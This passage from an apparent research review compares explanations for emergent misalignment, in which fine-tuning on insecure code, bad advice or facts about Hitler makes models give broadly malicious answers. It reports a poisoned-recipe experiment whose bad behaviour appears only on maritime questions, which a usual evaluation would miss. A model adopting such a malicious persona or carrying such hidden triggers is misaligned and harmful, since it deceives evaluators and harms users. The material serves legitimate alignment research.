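Suppose 99 per cent of the characters a model has learned are well-meaning, 0.99 per cent are generally malicious, and 0.01 per cent are malicious only about code. A well-meaning character writes insecure code by mistake 1 per cent of the time, and both kinds of malicious character write it half the time. After two examples of insecure code, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 95 per cent that the author is generally malicious. Further examples leave the ratio of generally malicious to code-only malicious characters at 99 to 1, because both fit the examples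 equally well. Insecure code written for a security class would not have the same effect, since a well-meaning teacher would write it too.

This explains the control experiment, but it also implies that a model trained on 6,000 examples should give malicious answers nearly all the time, when the real figure was 6 or 20 per cent. Evans describes the fine-tuned model as a mixture of the old helpful persona and several bad ones, which fits these rates but doesn't predict them.

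If models infer a character, harmless examples should also make them misaligned. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about Hitler, such as his taste in music, none of which identifies him on its own. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the examples contained no politics. This is a good test because reversed safety training gives no reason to expect this result. The evidence would be stronger if the team had settled the experiment's design in advance, but Evans says they "played around with things a bit" to get the effect.

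Nadaf contrasts inference about a character with what he calls accumulation, in which the parameter changes that help a model write bad code also affect its other behaviour as a by-product. He tested the two accounts on one model with 14 billion parameters.

First he had the model process the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, any difference in its activations came from how the instruction described the speaker. He did this for four subjects, and the resulting directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. The model therefore had a representation of recklessness shared across these subjects before any harmful fine-tuning.

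Nadaf then blocked these directions while fine-tuning the model. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. He also spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects instead of one. If the breadth of the misalignment is a by-product, this should weaken the effect, but if the model infers a character, it should strengthen it, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser. Misalignment increased, which fits the second explanation.

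This favours inference, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the learning rather than its spread. The educational control, whose usual effect inference explains well, also did not work in this model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley and colleagues' code, the insecure version led to 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

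### Evidence against a simple change of character

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. If fine-tuning only replaced the default assistant with a villain, the model should still play other characters well. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times.

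GPT-4o's answers became cruder after fine-tuning. It gave one of the two extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its answers for a given character also became less consistent. Across four families of models, consistency fell by 60 per cent with secure code and 75 per cent with insecure code, so much of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. The evidence for a collapse specific to misalignment is the difference between the secure-code and insecure-code results, which is much smaller than the insecure-code figures alone.

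Costa and Vicente also cite Li and colleagues, who found that a question's distance from the training examples, measured inside the model before fine-tuning, predicts how harmful the answer will be afterwards. Telling a model to play an evil character produces a different pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning causes a general switch to an evil persona. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. An explanation therefore has to account for why some questions are affected more than others.

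### Whether there is one thing to explain

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) sort the explanations into three groups: a latent persona, the intent implied by the training data, and properties of the training process. They point out that researchers have supported each with evidence from different models, data and training settings, so nobody can yet test one against another.

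To make comparison easier, they fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is a shift of 0.2, because it uses up a fifth of the room that was left. Insecure code had an average score of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

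Two models with the same misalignment rate may therefore be misaligned in different ways and for different reasons. The persona account could explain one model's misalignment, and the erosion of safety training could explain the other's. Domingues and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick cure with 120 examples of secure code. The later experiments are a reason to check whether response length also explains that result before basing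 a theory on it, though they don't show that it does.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Better experiments may settle some of these disputes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

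They found many explanations that passed their tests. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms matched its internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, a and b, and should switch on only if exactly one of them is 1. It calculates two internal values:

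u = a + b

w = 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise

The network switches on if u − 2w is greater than 0.5. One researcher says that u records whether at least one input is 1 and w records whether both are. On this account, the network switches on if the first is true and the second is false. Another researcher says that the network counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are.

They could test their explanations by copying u or w from one run into another. If they copy u = 2 from a run with two 1s into a run with only one, u − 2w is 2 and the network stays on, as both explanations predict. Both explanations also correctly predict the result of every other such swap.

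One reply is to use stricter causal tests. If someone sets u to 3 and w to 1, u − 2w is 1 and the network switches on. Only the second explanation predicts this. But the first researcher could answer that u is never 3 in normal use, so their explanation is still correct for everything the network actually does.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic alternative of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network well enough. To reduce misalignment, engineers could suppress the toxic persona feature or restore the assistant feature without deciding which matters more. This is reasonable as long as they know under what conditions the remedy works.

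Those conditions can be hard to find. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on a few poisonous fish recipes mixed into a large set of normal ones. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Someone who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that diluting the bad examples had solved the problem.

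Researchers can also judge explanations by several standards at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a list of explanatory virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They include accuracy, simplicity, how many different facts an explanation unifies, and whether it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the same facts.

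The persona account does well on unity because it covers models trained on bad code, bad advice and facts about Hitler. It is easy to vary if it says only that the model has adopted a bad character, because people can choose a cruel, sarcastic or incompetent character to suit the result. Wang and colleagues made it more specific. They found that models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. A theory can have all these virtues and still be false, so the virtues are more useful for choosing which explanation to test next than for deciding which one is true.

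### Tests that would separate the rival accounts

To separate inference from accumulation, researchers could repeat Nadaf's four-subject experiment in models where the educational control works. They would also need a way to block the spread of bad behaviour while the model still learns to write insecure code. If blocking the shared directions removed the harmful answers elsewhere but left the insecure code, it would be much clearer that those directions cause the spread.

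Costa and Vicente's questionnaire could help distinguish a change of character from damage to the model's ability to play characters. Researchers could take a model without fine-tuning, steer it with the toxic persona feature until it was as misaligned as a fine-tuned one, and ask it the same questions in the same roles. If its answers became as extreme and inconsistent as the fine-tuned model's, there would be little reason to treat the damage as a separate process. If it still played the other characters well, fine-tuning must be doing more than strengthening that feature.

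A broader test would use Domingues and colleagues' eight measures on a dataset that nobody has tried. Before training, supporters of each account would publish how much they expect each behaviour to rise. Wang and colleagues could base their forecast on which features the new examples activate, and Zhang and colleagues could base theirs on the model's activations for each test question. Everyone would use the same model and settings, with several seeds. Some test questions should resemble the training examples, because misalignment can appear only on such questions.
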